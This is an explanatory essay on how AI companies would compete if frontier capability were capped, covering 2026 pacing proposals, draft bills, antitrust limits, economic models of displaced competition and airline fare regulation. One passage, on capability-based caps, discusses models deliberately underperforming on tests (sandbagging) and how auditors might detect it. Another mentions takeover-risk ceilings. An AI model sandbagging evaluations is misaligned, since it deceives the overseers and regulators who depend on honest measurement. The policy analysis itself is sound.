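# How AI companies would compete if frontier capability were capped

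## What a capability cap would limit and what it would leave free

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and a few other companies build general-purpose AI models and sell access to them. A *frontier model* is one at or near the highest general capability reached so far. Making one requires *training*, a very large computation in which thousands of chips adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts text and other data well. The first and largest stage is *pre-training*. *Post-training* then shapes how the model behaves and what it is good at, such as writing software or refusing dangerous requests. *Inference* is running the finished model to answer requests. An *agent* is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools, accounts or software. Agents use a lot of inference because one task can take hundreds of calls to the model.

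AI companies must divide their chip capacity, which the industry calls *compute*, among training, research experiments and inference. They cannot sell the compute they use for research.

A *capability cap* is a limit on how capable a company's models may be, or on how fast they may improve. It is *binding* if the company would otherwise go further. A cap far above anything a company plans to build has no effect on that company, and the same cap can bind the leader while its rivals can still improve. According to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, notes that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If the cap were set at the leader's present level, its nearest rivals would probably reach it within months, and all of them would then be selling models of about the same capability. They would have to win customers on *uncapped dimensions*,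 meaning features that buyers value and the cap does not limit, such as price, speed or convenience.

### The proposals of 2026

*Pacing* is the current policy term for deliberately slowing frontier development without necessarily stopping it. Much of the worry behind it is about *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI models do more and more of the work of building their successors. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

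In June, Anthropic floated a global mechanism to slow or even pause development, according to Scientific American. That summer, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace the frontier. A week later, in August, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *How to pace the US frontier*, which set out four options for domestic regulation. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. Other major developers backed him, while policymakers' reactions were mixed, according to White in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. At the end of November, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

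*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious bills before Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft and the only one with sponsors from both parties, who announced their outline on November 19 (Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing regime. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.

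No general capability cap was in force in early December 2026. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier-AI laws, but according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), these cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A company can comply with such rules and still build as strong a model as it likes.

### Six forms of cap

Proposals differ mostly in what a regulator would have to measure, and that choice largely settles what companies could still compete on.

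| Form of cap | What the regulator measures | Whom it binds | What stays free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on training compute | Computation that goes into training or research | Companies that would otherwise use more | Better algorithms and data, all inference, price, product design |
| Ceiling on measured capability | Scores on tests of general or dangerous abilities | Companies at the ceiling, so the leader first | Cost, speed, interface, any ability the tests miss |
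| Approval before release | Safety test results or an assessor's estimate of risk | Developers with a new frontier model to release | Sale of approved models; internal training and use, unless the law reaches them too |
| Minimum share of compute for outside customers | The split between customers' use and the company's own | Companies that want more for themselves than the remainder | Release of any model, price, the kind of service on offer |
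| Waiting period before a model helps build the next | When the model finished training, and what staff use it for | Companies whose newest model would speed up their research | Immediate sale of the model; research by people and older models |
| Limit on the rate of improvement | Change in capability between two dates | Companies able to improve faster | Improvement up to the limit, and every uncapped dimension |

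**Training compute.** In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) sorts pacing into input limits, safety gates and speed limits, and thinks a lasting policy would combine all three in sequence. Compute ceilings are input limits, which he says are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, though he thinks they also look fairly easy to game. The SAFE draft comes close to a compute ceiling, since it would let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, make companies specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to frontier development.

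A narrower California bill, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving labs can devote to recursive self-improvement. The state's emergency services office would adjust the limits every quarter, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). State bills matter because none of the three federal bills would override stronger state laws. Amodei also says that a federal law should mainly set a minimum standard and that states should be free to go further in most areas, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

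A cap on capability itself requires a way to measure it. The AI Futures Project suggests something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, preferably with some private tests added so that companies cannot train for them. A company near the cap would have a motive to make its model deliberately underperform on the tests, which is known as sandbagging. The group thinks auditors could probably catch this by training the model further on the tested tasks and by having AI auditors search the company's research for signs of it. The group's own first option is a temporary halt to all improvement in frontier capability, which is in effect a fixed cap for a limited time. It would cover models that a company keeps in-house as well as those it sells.

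**Approval.** The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company can release an advanced model. A rule that applies only at release would still let a company train a stronger model and use it internally. The SAFE draft partly closes this gap by having government evaluators inside the companies test models before internal deployment as well. Amodei would let the government block internal training and deployment as well as commercial releases. His fifth principle sets capability thresholds beyond which a company could not train or deploy a model without matching gains in safety and security.

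How much such a gate blocks depends on its standard. In October Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The draft set the threshold for blocking a model at a threat of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably a step back from the government's existing power to stop a dangerous release.

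The AI Futures Project's fourth option replaces the capability test with a ceiling on risk. Outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate each company's contribution to the chance of catastrophe, which would have to stay under a limit, for example a 1% existential risk per month. That figure comes from an illustration in which regulation cuts the total chance of an AI takeover from 75% to around 40%. Spread over three companies and 18 months, 40% comes to roughly 1% per company per month. The group concedes that this is enormously high. The US aviation regulator allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A company under such a limit could still advance whenever it could make a good case for safety. It would also have a strong incentive to pressure the assessors, a weakness the group acknowledges.

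**Outside customers.** The same group's second option would make companies spend at least, say, 70% of their compute on inference for external customers, and a further 25% on safety research whose results they publish. If the customer share were 100%, the rule would amount to a pause, because no compute would remain for training. A company could get around the rule by having a customer generate training data on the company's models and sell it back. To prevent this, companies would also have to agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside and not to train on customer data or other logs from external use. The second promise would change their business, because they could no longer use customer traffic to improve their next models.

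**Waiting periods** vary widely in length. The AI Futures Project's third option would let companies use a model for AI research only once it is some months old, perhaps nine. Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could lengthen substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. During that time it will not use a new frontier-advancing model to make future models more capable, but safety and security work may go ahead. The Straits Times attributed the gap between 14 days and Amodei's own recommendation to the pressure on labs to balance safety against investors who want new models.

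Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated how much these waits would delay AI progress. The 14-day wait, if used throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress, would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The second delay is longer because each new generation of models has to wait in turn. Anthropic also put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, but Lifland estimates a median effect of only two or three days because other research continues. These forecasts are highly uncertain, but they suggest that a cap's stated length is a poor guide to how much it slows progress.

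Under a waiting period, a company may sell its new model on the day it is ready but must wait before its own researchers may use it to develop the next one. Customers, including rivals, can therefore have the model before those researchers may use it for that work.

A cap could limit how fast capabilities improve. The clearest legislative example is the SAFE draft, which bounds the growth of capabilities. The effect on competition would depend heavily on whether the limit applies to each company or to the frontier as a whole. If each company may improve only by a set amount each year, the leader keeps its lead, because a follower improving at the maximum rate can't catch a leader doing the same. Followers can catch up if the limit applies only to the frontier.

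### Where 30 units of compute go

Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and uses 60 for development and 40 to serve customers. If a law then requires it to give 70 units to outside customers, its compute for development falls by half, to 30, while its capacity for customers rises by 75%.

The company needs demand for those 30 extra units. It can cut its price until customers use them all, raise usage limits, let the model work longer on each request, or promote agents that use far more inference than chat. Its rivals are under the same law and also have spare capacity, so selling the extra units at the old price would be hard.

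If too few customers come, the effect of the cap depends on which compute the law counts. If it counts only compute in use, development may use at most three-sevenths as much as outside customers do (30 divided by 70). With customers still at 40 units, the company can use about 17 for development and must leave about 43 idle. Every 7 additional units that customers use would allow 3 more for development, so the company has a reason to win usage even at a loss. If the law instead counts all the compute a company owns, serving only 40 units is a breach, and the company must find more customers or get rid of chips.

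A percentage also grows with the company. One that doubles its compute to 200 units, and finds customers for 140, has 60 for development again. The AI Futures Project's answer is to have the government measure capabilities and keep adjusting the percentages. (With its 25% safety minimum on top, the original company would have just 5 units left for capability work.)

If the compute rule were replaced with a ban on releasing any model stronger than today's, the company would not have to move any compute. It could keep 60 units on development, train a stronger model and use it in-house, perhaps to make its existing products cheaper to run. Customers would get the same capability as before, with the same 40 units devoted to products. Some compute would probably shift to products anyway, since a model the company cannot sell brings in no direct revenue, but a company that expected the ban to end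 soon would want to have the next model ready.

The customer minimum slows the building of stronger models and puts more capacity on the market, but the company can still release whatever it builds with its remaining 30 units. A release ban has nearly the opposite effect. Price competition should be fiercer under the customer minimum, while the ban should widen the gap between what companies have in-house and what the public can use.

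### The case against

Amodei, the best-known advocate of pacing AI development, calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to doubt that AI can be built safely. Leicht also objects to a pause, because he thinks it would be a blunder to halt progress and resume it later from a worse position. Lifland, by contrast, wants to pause AI research as soon as possible while the US tries to negotiate an international slowdown with China.

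Any purely American cap faces the objection that China would catch up. The AI Futures Project puts the US lead in raw capability at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted, since much Chinese progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using algorithms discovered in the US. On those estimates, the US could keep a domestic cap for about a year before losing its lead. The group also warns that if an international deal collapsed, compute that had built up outside AI development could drive a very fast surge in capability. A company that had built a huge inference business under a cap could use its compute the same way once the cap was lifted.

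In Parekh's account, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft all agreed with Amodei's September essay within hours. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia supplies much of the industry's chips, dissented, and Washington then called the idea a hoax. Parekh's list does not include Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. Leicht reports that Zuckerberg has suggested Meta might move more of its compute from research to inference. Leicht sees a similar view in the investor David Sacks, who doubts that self-improvement is near and favors putting more compute into great products and less into a process that might prove uncontrollable.

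If companies can earn more from products than from the next training run, they will slow down without a regulator, which is some reason to doubt the need for a legal cap. But a company can reverse that choice as soon as a rival pulls ahead, which is when a legal cap would constrain it. Some companies also give up less than others by slowing down. Leicht notes that cynics see Meta as better at deploying mediocre products than at producing breakthroughs, and a company like that loses little when it has less compute for research.

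Others suspect Anthropic of self-interest. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) calls it "pretty convenient" for a company with billions of dollars coming in if its competitors stop developing, since its revenue would continue through a pause. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think the June call to slow down was genuine. Whatever anyone's motives are, the first complaint is right that a cap protects companies that already have customers, at least until rivals find another way to win those customers.

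Some critics think the offers are far too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon and says the driver needs to stop the car. He had earlier understood Amodei to be proposing a drop from 90 km/h to about 50, but after seeing the 14-day figure he revised the 50 to 85.

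### Why companies cannot simply agree on a cap

A company that slows down alone risks losing ground to those that do not, so the natural remedy is for all of them to slow down together, but that may be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they condemn a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, without hearing any justification. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause is, in form, a promise among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

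The legal risk rises with the strength of the commitment. Felstead considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it, and other developers pause similar models until someone has dealt with the problem. If each company decides for itself, under public pressure, the risk is low because there is no agreement. A formal pact carries the most risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor fall in between, though one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. The commitments, notifications, verification and penalties for defecting that would make a pause work are also what a plaintiff would use to prove that an agreement existed.

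Companies may not be able to defend a cap in court on safety grounds. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself could be the danger. Felstead acknowledges that courts might be more lenient with AI, since the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who aren't party to any transaction. A company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

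Felstead describes an agreement as the key element of a Section 1 case. It is not obvious that the executives who endorsed Amodei's September essay within hours of its publication made one. Anthropic's 14-day wait looks even safer legally because the company adopted it alone.

Legislation would remove most of the antitrust problem. Felstead writes that if a statute required developers to stop at a given threshold, obeying it would plainly not be a conspiracy. The statute would protect only what it required. Companies under a legal cap still could not agree on prices or divide up customers, so by law they would remain rivals on everything the cap left open.

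## When a limit on one dimension moves competition to another

A capability cap would free money and staff that companies could put into other features, which is *displaced competition*. But they would not necessarily compete harder on those features. Owners could take the money as profit instead. Companies might even invest less in the rest of the product, because some features are worth little without a better model. A few small economic models show when to expect each result.

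### What happens to the price

Suppose two companies each pay 2 to serve a customer for a month. Customers value the leader's model at 10 and the follower's at 7. The follower can cut its price to 2 before it loses money, which would leave a customer 5 better off (7 minus 2). The leader has to offer customers at least as much, so it can charge about 5. It earns 3 per customer, which is the gap in value between the two models, and the follower sells nothing.

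If a law then caps both models at a value of 7, customers have no reason to pay more for one than the other. Each company can take the whole market by charging slightly less than its rival, so they undercut each other until the price reaches 2 and neither makes a profit. Economists call this *Bertrand competition*. Two sellers are enough to remove all profit if their products are the same, each can serve every customer, and customers move freely to the cheaper one. AI companies meet those conditions only in part. A company short of chips cannot take on all its rival's customers. *Switching costs*, which are the money, time, data or familiar habits a customer loses by moving to a rival, also keep prices up.

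Customers gain nothing from the price cut in this example, because they pay 3 less for a model that is worth 3 less to them. The leader bears the whole loss. Customers would gain if the cap were set at the leader's current level of 10 and the follower caught up. The price would again fall to 2, and each customer would get 8 more in value than they pay, instead of 5.

A cap changes the follower's incentives more than the leader's. Suppose the follower cuts its cost per customer from 2 to 1. Before the cap, it still wins no customers, because the leader can drop its price to 4 and earn 2 on each. Once the models are equal, the follower can charge just under 2, take the market and earn almost 1 per customer. A new feature that customers value at 1 would have the same effect. Before the cap, any improvement worth less than 3 earns the follower nothing. The leader gains 1 per customer from a cost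 saving of 1 with or without a cap. On this reasoning, the extra effort on cost and features should come mostly from companies that were behind.

### Why companies look for another difference

*Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation* (Shaked and Sutton, 1982) models how companies choose product quality when they can foresee a price war. In the model, companies decide whether to enter a market, then choose their product's quality, and set prices last because prices are easier to change than products. All buyers want quality, but richer buyers will pay more for it. Production costs nothing, so two companies with the same quality would drive the price to zero. One therefore picks the highest quality possible, the other picks a lower one, and both make a profit.

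Quality in this model has a fixed upper limit, and lowering that limit works like a cap. When the two products are fairly close in quality, the leader's revenue is proportional to the quality gap divided by the leader's quality, and the follower's to the same gap divided by the follower's quality. If a cap cuts the leader's quality from 10 to 8 while the follower's stays at 7, the leader's revenue falls by 58% and the follower's by two-thirds. The follower loses revenue even though the cap does not change its product, because the leader now has to compete for the same buyers at a lower price. The follower could recover some revenue by lowering its own quality and leaving the top of the market to the leader.

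With three or more companies, offering lower quality no longer avoids a price war. They all choose the top permitted quality and make no profit. A company that moved down alone would have no sales, because competition among the others would make the best product so cheap that nobody would want a worse one. Frontier AI looks more like this case. But the result requires the richest buyer to have between two and four times the income of the poorest. Shaked and Sutton note that a wider spread of incomes leaves room for more products, and the buyers of AI range from students to banks.

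Companies' products can also differ without one being better for everyone. *On the Nature of Competition with Differentiated Products* (Gabszewicz and Thisse, 1986) distinguishes vertical from horizontal differentiation. Products differ vertically if every buyer would choose the same one at equal prices, which gives its seller an absolute advantage. They differ horizontally if buyers would disagree, as they might about a model's writing style or how well it fits the software they already use. A capability cap would rule out much of the vertical differentiation but still allow horizontal differentiation. That would let several companies keep loyal customers and earn a margin with equally capable models, without necessarily harming anyone.

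Offering several quality tiers would help a company less under a cap. Mussa and Rosen (1978) showed in *Monopoly and Product Quality* that a monopolist gives less demanding customers a worse product than competition would, so that it can charge demanding customers more for the better one. A cap on the top tier reduces what demanding customers will pay, but the monopolist can still keep the lower tier's quality down. A company with equally capable rivals can't, because a rival would offer the better version at cost.

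Most ways of standing out require spending in advance. *Endogenous sunk costs* are outlays, such as advertising and research, that a company chooses to make so that buyers value its product more, and that it cannot recover. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure*, Sutton studied how such spending shapes an industry, using twenty food and drink markets in six countries. Where the spending works, a bigger market does not attract many more competitors, because the leaders spend more as the market grows and newcomers cannot keep up.

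A frontier training run is a very large endogenous sunk cost. Sutton's later book on technology uses a number, alpha, to measure how much a company can benefit from its research spending, according to *Technological concentrations* in Times Higher Education. A cap pushes alpha towards zero for research that would take a model past the limit, at least while the company can't sell or use the result. Reaching the top then costs less, more companies can afford it, and the price war gets worse. But if advertising or exclusive deals with phone makers have a high alpha, the spending race can start again there, and the number of companies stays small.

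### When less capability makes other effort worth more

Price aside, a company has to decide how much to put into its other features. Let *q* be its capability and *x* its effort on something else, such as speed. Suppose that

profit = 10*q* + 6*x* + *kqx* − *q*²/2 − *x*²/2.

The squared terms are costs, which rise faster the more the company does. If *k* is negative, capability and the other effort are *substitutes*, so less of one makes the other more worthwhile. If *k* is positive, they are *complements*, so less of one makes the other less worthwhile.

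The company raises *x* until one more unit would add nothing to profit, which happens at *x* = 6 + *kq*. It chooses capability the same way, which gives *q* = 10 + *kx*. Solving the two equations together gives the uncapped choices below, and setting *q* = 4 in the first gives the capped ones.

| Relation | *k* | *q* without a cap | *x* without a cap | *x* when the cap holds *q* at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
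| Substitutes | −0.5 | 9.33 | 1.33 | 4 |
| Unrelated | 0 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Complements | +0.5 | 17.33 | 14.67 | 8 |

The same cap triples the other effort when *k* is −0.5 and nearly halves it when *k* is +0.5. Profit falls in every row (from 50.7 to 40 with substitutes). It must fall when a company has no competitors, because the company could have chosen a capability of 4 without a law.

The rule does not depend on these particular numbers. Write *P* for profit and use subscripts for rates of change, so that *P*ₓ is what a little more *x* adds to profit. At the company's best choice, *P*ₓ = 0. If *q* changes, *x* has to change with it to keep *P*ₓ at zero:

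*P*ₓ_q_ · d*q* + *P*ₓₓ · d*x* = 0, so d*x*/d*q* = −*P*ₓ_q_ / *P*ₓₓ.

At a maximum *P*ₓₓ is negative, so d*x*/d*q* has the same sign as *P*ₓ_q_, which measures how an extra unit of capability changes the payoff from an extra unit of *x*. A cap lowers *q*, so it raises *x* if *P*ₓ_q_ is negative and lowers *x* if *P*ₓ_q_ is positive. For a large cut in capability, *P*ₓ_q_ has to keep the same sign over the whole range of the cut.

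Capability and other features need the same engineers and chips, so they are substitutes in cost. But customers may value a feature more when the model behind it is better, which would make the two complements in revenue. A cap on capability moves competition to other features only if the substitution effect is stronger.

| Effort on | Why a cap could raise it | Why a cap could lower it |
|---|---|---|
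| Cheaper answers | Similar models sell on price, and freed engineers can work on cost | Fewer tasks are worth giving to the model, so each saving applies to less use |
| Speed | Users who need several attempts care more about how long each takes | Speed is useless on tasks that the model cannot do |
| Checks that catch a model's mistakes | A weaker model makes more of them | Checks are wasted on a model that fails too often |
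| Agents' access to accounts and software | Each connection gives customers a reason to stay | A less capable agent can do less with its access |
| Users' data for training | Data may help with style and personal fit | The data cannot buy capability beyond the cap |
| Advertising | Similar products leave brand as a reason to choose | There is less news to advertise |

On balance, cheaper answers and error-catching look like substitutes for capability. It is harder to tell whether agents' access to software is a substitute or a complement. If today's agents are good enough to do useful work, companies would still have good reason to connect them to more software under a cap at the present level, but they might not under a much lower one. The case for complements is strongest for training data. In *Power Couple?*, a study of AI and renewable energy, Gui and Dai (2026) refer to an "AI flywheel"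 in which wider use produces data that improves the model, which brings still wider use. Once a model reached the cap, more data could no longer raise its capability, so companies would lose one motive for winning users at a loss.

A cap's effect on other kinds of competition may also change over time. Gui and Dai suggest that each advance in AI can now create disproportionate value by opening up new uses, but that this may fade as fewer major uses remain to be opened up. If so, an early cap would take away more of the reason to improve everything around the model, whereas in a mature market a cap would be more likely to shift effort toward those improvements.

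### Two companies and one prize

A cap can benefit companies that compete with each other, though it never benefits a company with no rivals. Suppose two equal companies compete for a market worth 100. Each company's share is proportional to *q*^0.6 × *x*^0.4, where *q* is now the money it spends on capability and *x* is the money it spends on everything else.

Spending 1% more on capability raises a company's score by 0.6%. If the market is evenly split, the company's share then rises by a quarter of that, or 0.15 percentage points. The market is worth 100, so the company gains 0.15. It keeps increasing its spending until another 1% would also cost 0.15, which happens when its spending on capability, *q*, is 15. The same calculation for its spending on other effort, *x*, gives 10. Each company therefore spends 25 in total, gets half the market, worth 50, and makes a profit of 25.

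If a cap holds *q* at 5, the best *x* is still 10. Both products get worse by the same amount, so the split stays even and an extra 1% of *x* wins as much as it did before. The cap therefore doesn't move any competition to *x*. Each company keeps the 10 it saves, and its profit rises from 25 to 35, because the two companies' spending on capability had largely cancelled out.

Both companies would be better off under such a cap, yet each would want to break it. If one goes back to choosing freely while the other keeps to *q* = 5 and *x* = 10, the one that breaks the cap makes about 41 and the other about 21. *Multi-activity contests* (Arbatskaya and Mialon, 2010), which sets out the general model behind this example, finds that the temptation to break the cap is greatest when the prize is large, the cap is tight and the capped activity matters a lot. A race for frontier AI fits that description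 well, so governments have a reason to enforce a cap even if every company says it wants one.

Arbatskaya and Mialon's general result is that a cap increases total effort on other activities if and only if it makes the contest more even. Suppose the leader can build capability about six times as cheaply as its rival and takes 75% of the market. Each company then spends 7.5 on other effort, because a little more effort changes the outcome less in a lopsided contest. A cap that holds both to the same capability makes the contest even, and each spends 10. The rival gains, but the leader's profit falls from 56 to at most 40, so the leader has good reason to oppose the cap.

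A cap can also make a contest less even. Two companies might be evenly matched overall because one has the best model and the other has far more users and its own devices to sell through. If a cap makes their models equal, the company with more users pulls ahead. If it ends up with 75% of the market, each company's effort on things other than capability falls from 10 to 7.5. AI companies differ a good deal in such strengths, so the same cap could intensify competition between one pair of companies and weaken it between another.

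These results change if companies cannot take the savings as profit. Suppose each company has to spend its full budget of 25, for example because it has signed long contracts for chips and cannot resell them. With *q* capped at 5, the other 20 goes into *x*, up from 10. The two companies still split the market evenly, so the cap leaves their profit at 25. Committed resources can therefore cause displacement even when incentives alone would not. How much is displaced depends on what else the resources can be used for. Chips can run models for customers, but a researcher who specialises in large training runs may be less useful in sales.

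The result also depends on the formula, which multiplies *q* by *x*, so a company that spends nothing on one of them gets nothing. Hausken (2016) considers efforts that add up instead, so a contestant can do well without one of them. If each share is proportional to the sum of the square roots of *q* and *x*, both companies start by spending 6.25 on each. Capping *q* at 1 then raises *x* to about 9.4, so roughly 60% of the money saved on *q* goes to *x*. The additive version may suit price cuts and advertising better, because they can win customers for a mediocre model.

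Building capability takes months, but a company can change a price or a campaign in days. In the model in *Dynamic Multi-Activity Contests* (Arbatskaya and Mialon, 2012), rivals see each other's long-run efforts before choosing short-run ones, and total spending is always lower than when they choose everything at once. The example above may therefore overstate how much AI companies waste on efforts that cancel out, and how much a cap would save them.

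### Effort goes where the reward can be measured

None of this shows which uncapped features would get the extra effort. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies a similar question inside organisations: how to pay someone who has several tasks when only some are easy to measure. Its main example of this *multitask problem* is a plan to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics of such plans feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing. Likewise, a factory that pays by the piece may get more pieces of worse quality, or worn-out machines.

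Effort shifts between tasks because they compete for the same attention. In the simplest version of the model, the burden on the worker depends only on total effort, so more time on one task makes time on every other task more burdensome. Any effort the worker makes for pay then goes to whatever pays best. If an essential task goes unmeasured, the best contract can be a fixed wage with no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why home-remodelling contracts seldom reward finishing on time, though delays can badly disrupt a household. A contractor with a bonus for speed would skimp on care and good advice, which are hard to write into a contract.

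An employer can get more effort on a task by paying more for it or by paying less for the tasks that compete with it. Holmstrom (2018) sets out this choice in his Nobel lecture slides and lists scandals in which incentives went wrong, including fake performance at the bank Wells Fargo and the oil company BP's Gulf spill. He blames the spill on excessive incentives for output at the expense of safety.

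A capability cap removes the reward for capability work beyond the limit, but the effort it frees can go to another feature that buyers see rather than to one the market neglects. Suppose a company's cost is half the square of its total effort, so the marginal cost of effort equals the total so far. Buyers pay 5 per unit of effort on capability, 3 per unit on speed, and nothing for good behaviour in rare situations, because they can't observe it. Without a cap, the company puts all its effort, 5 units, into capability. If a cap allows only 1 unit of capability, the company adds 2 units of speed and stops, because a fourth unit of effort would cost more than the 3 it earns. Total effort falls from 5 to 3, and behaviour in rare situations still gets none.

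Companies, like people, do some work they aren't paid for. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that workers will put in some effort without a bonus, and that an employer who pays a fixed wage can direct this effort to the neglected task. But no employer can put an AI company on a fixed wage. As long as customers reward speed or low prices, companies will still have an incentive to compete on them, even if the reward for capability is reduced.

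The problem is smaller when work on one task makes another easier. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach higher-level thinking, rewarding test scores improves both. In AI, a tool that traces why a model gives slow or wasteful answers might also reveal why it sometimes gives dangerous ones, in which case pressure to cut costs would also improve safety somewhat. Whether buyers or regulators can measure a feature still matters more than whether the cap restricts it.

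### Lessons from price ceilings

Governments have limited prices far more often than quality. *The Upside-down Economics of Regulated and Otherwise Rigid Prices* (Mulligan and Tsui, 2016) collects cases in which sellers responded to price limits by changing the product. When the United States controlled the price of candy bars during the Second World War, makers put less candy in each bar. Regulators had tried to prevent this by tying the price ceiling to the weight printed on the package, but the bars had weighed more than that, so makers could shrink them and still comply. Japanese doctors working under limits on the price per visit often told patients to come back, and even split injections in half to make two visits necessary.

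Customers and sellers can also leave the controlled market. When the US Federal Reserve limited the interest that banks could pay on time deposits, the rule helped the Eurodollar market grow, where banks outside the United States take deposits in dollars. A capability cap has the same weakness if buyers can switch to a foreign or openly published model that the cap does not cover.

A price ceiling makes sellers lower quality, so price ceilings are poor evidence for harder competition on quality. A price fixed above cost, as airfares were under regulation, makes sellers raise quality, because each extra customer brings a profit worth spending money to win. A capability cap leaves companies free to set their prices, so some of the competition can go into price cuts, which leave them with less money for everything else.

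Mulligan and Tsui also model a ceiling on quality itself, which is closer to a capability cap. Such a ceiling makes each unit cheaper to produce and can make buyers want more units. In their example, a household that needs a certain amount of food buys more bags of groceries if less of each bag is fit to eat. In their numerical version, a buyer who has 0.75 units of quality 1 would pay 0.25 per unit for a little more. If quality falls to 0.9, the buyer would pay about 0.29. A ceiling is sure to raise the quantity sold if buyers find it at least as easy to replace quality with quantity as to do without the service.

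The same could happen with AI. A programmer who needs working code may run a weaker model several times and pay for every attempt. Sales of inference would rise under the cap even though nobody had improved the product. Demand would fall for tasks that the weaker model can't solve in any number of attempts.

In this model, a slight limit on quality does little harm because the price can still adjust, but a slight limit on price can do much more. In one example with a price ceiling set right at the market price, quality can settle at about 36% of its efficient level, with 12% more units sold. The worst effects of price control therefore do not apply to a capability cap unless a government also limits prices.

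A ceiling on quality may even raise producers' profits at consumers' expense, because it weakens the competition that would otherwise reduce those profits. This agrees with the result for the contest between equals, although Mulligan and Tsui assume many small sellers who take the market price as given. They also find that, unless supply is fixed, producers gain only if buyers respond by purchasing more.

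### What to look for in real industries

A regulated industry is useful evidence of how AI companies would compete under a cap only if its limit constrained several rivals at once. If the limit constrained only the leader, the others could still catch up on the limited feature, and observers could easily mistake that progress for competition that had moved to another dimension.

Where competition moves also depends on whether companies can set their own prices, and whether the price is above the cost of serving one more customer. When prices are fixed well above that cost, rivals have the money and the motive to spend on service. Companies that can set their own prices may compete by lowering them instead, and leave features much as they were.

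The technology also matters, because engineers can sometimes put the same improvement into either the limited feature or one the limit doesn't cover. This substitution on the cost side should push effort towards the second. Competition is more likely to move to a feature that buyers can see before they pay, because companies have less reason to improve something buyers notice only after years of use, however much it matters to them.

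Competition should also shift more to other features where companies own equipment that they cannot sell or leave idle. If company accounts show that spending on other features stayed flat after a limit and profits rose, companies kept the savings, as the equal rivals with free budgets did. If that spending jumped and profits did not, fixed commitments are a likely cause. The best test comes when a government lifts the limit. Companies that moved their effort because of the limit should then move some of it back, whereas a trend that would have happened anyway should continue.

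## Airlines under fixed fares and a speed limit

From 1938 to 1978 the US government controlled fares on flights between states, and airlines competed on almost everything else. Since 1973 it has also kept civil aircraft below the speed of sound over land. Both limits applied to all competing airlines. Because the fare controls ended, we can check whether airlines went back to competing on price.

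### Forty years of fixed fares

The Civil Aeronautics Board, a federal agency, decided which airlines could fly between cities in different states and what they could charge. Borenstein and Rose (2014), in *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?*, write that during the Depression airline executives were as eager as policymakers to replace market pricing with government coordination. The Board let existing airlines keep their routes and admitted no new national airline after 1938. An airline that wanted to enter a rival's route had to show that it would not harm that rival. In 1958 a single airline carried at least 90% of the traffic on 23 of the 100 largest routes, and two airlines together carried that much on another 57.

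The Board approved general fare increases when airlines proposed them, but it usually refused discounts, even for worse service. An airline with older, slower and less comfortable aircraft could not charge less than a rival with new ones, so airlines replaced their fleets sooner. They also competed on legroom, meals, entertainment and lounges. Braniff built an advertising campaign called "Air Strip" around its flight attendants' designer uniforms.

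Frequent flights cost airlines far more than meals did. Travellers want a flight at the right hour with a free seat, so an airline could win them from its rivals by flying more often.

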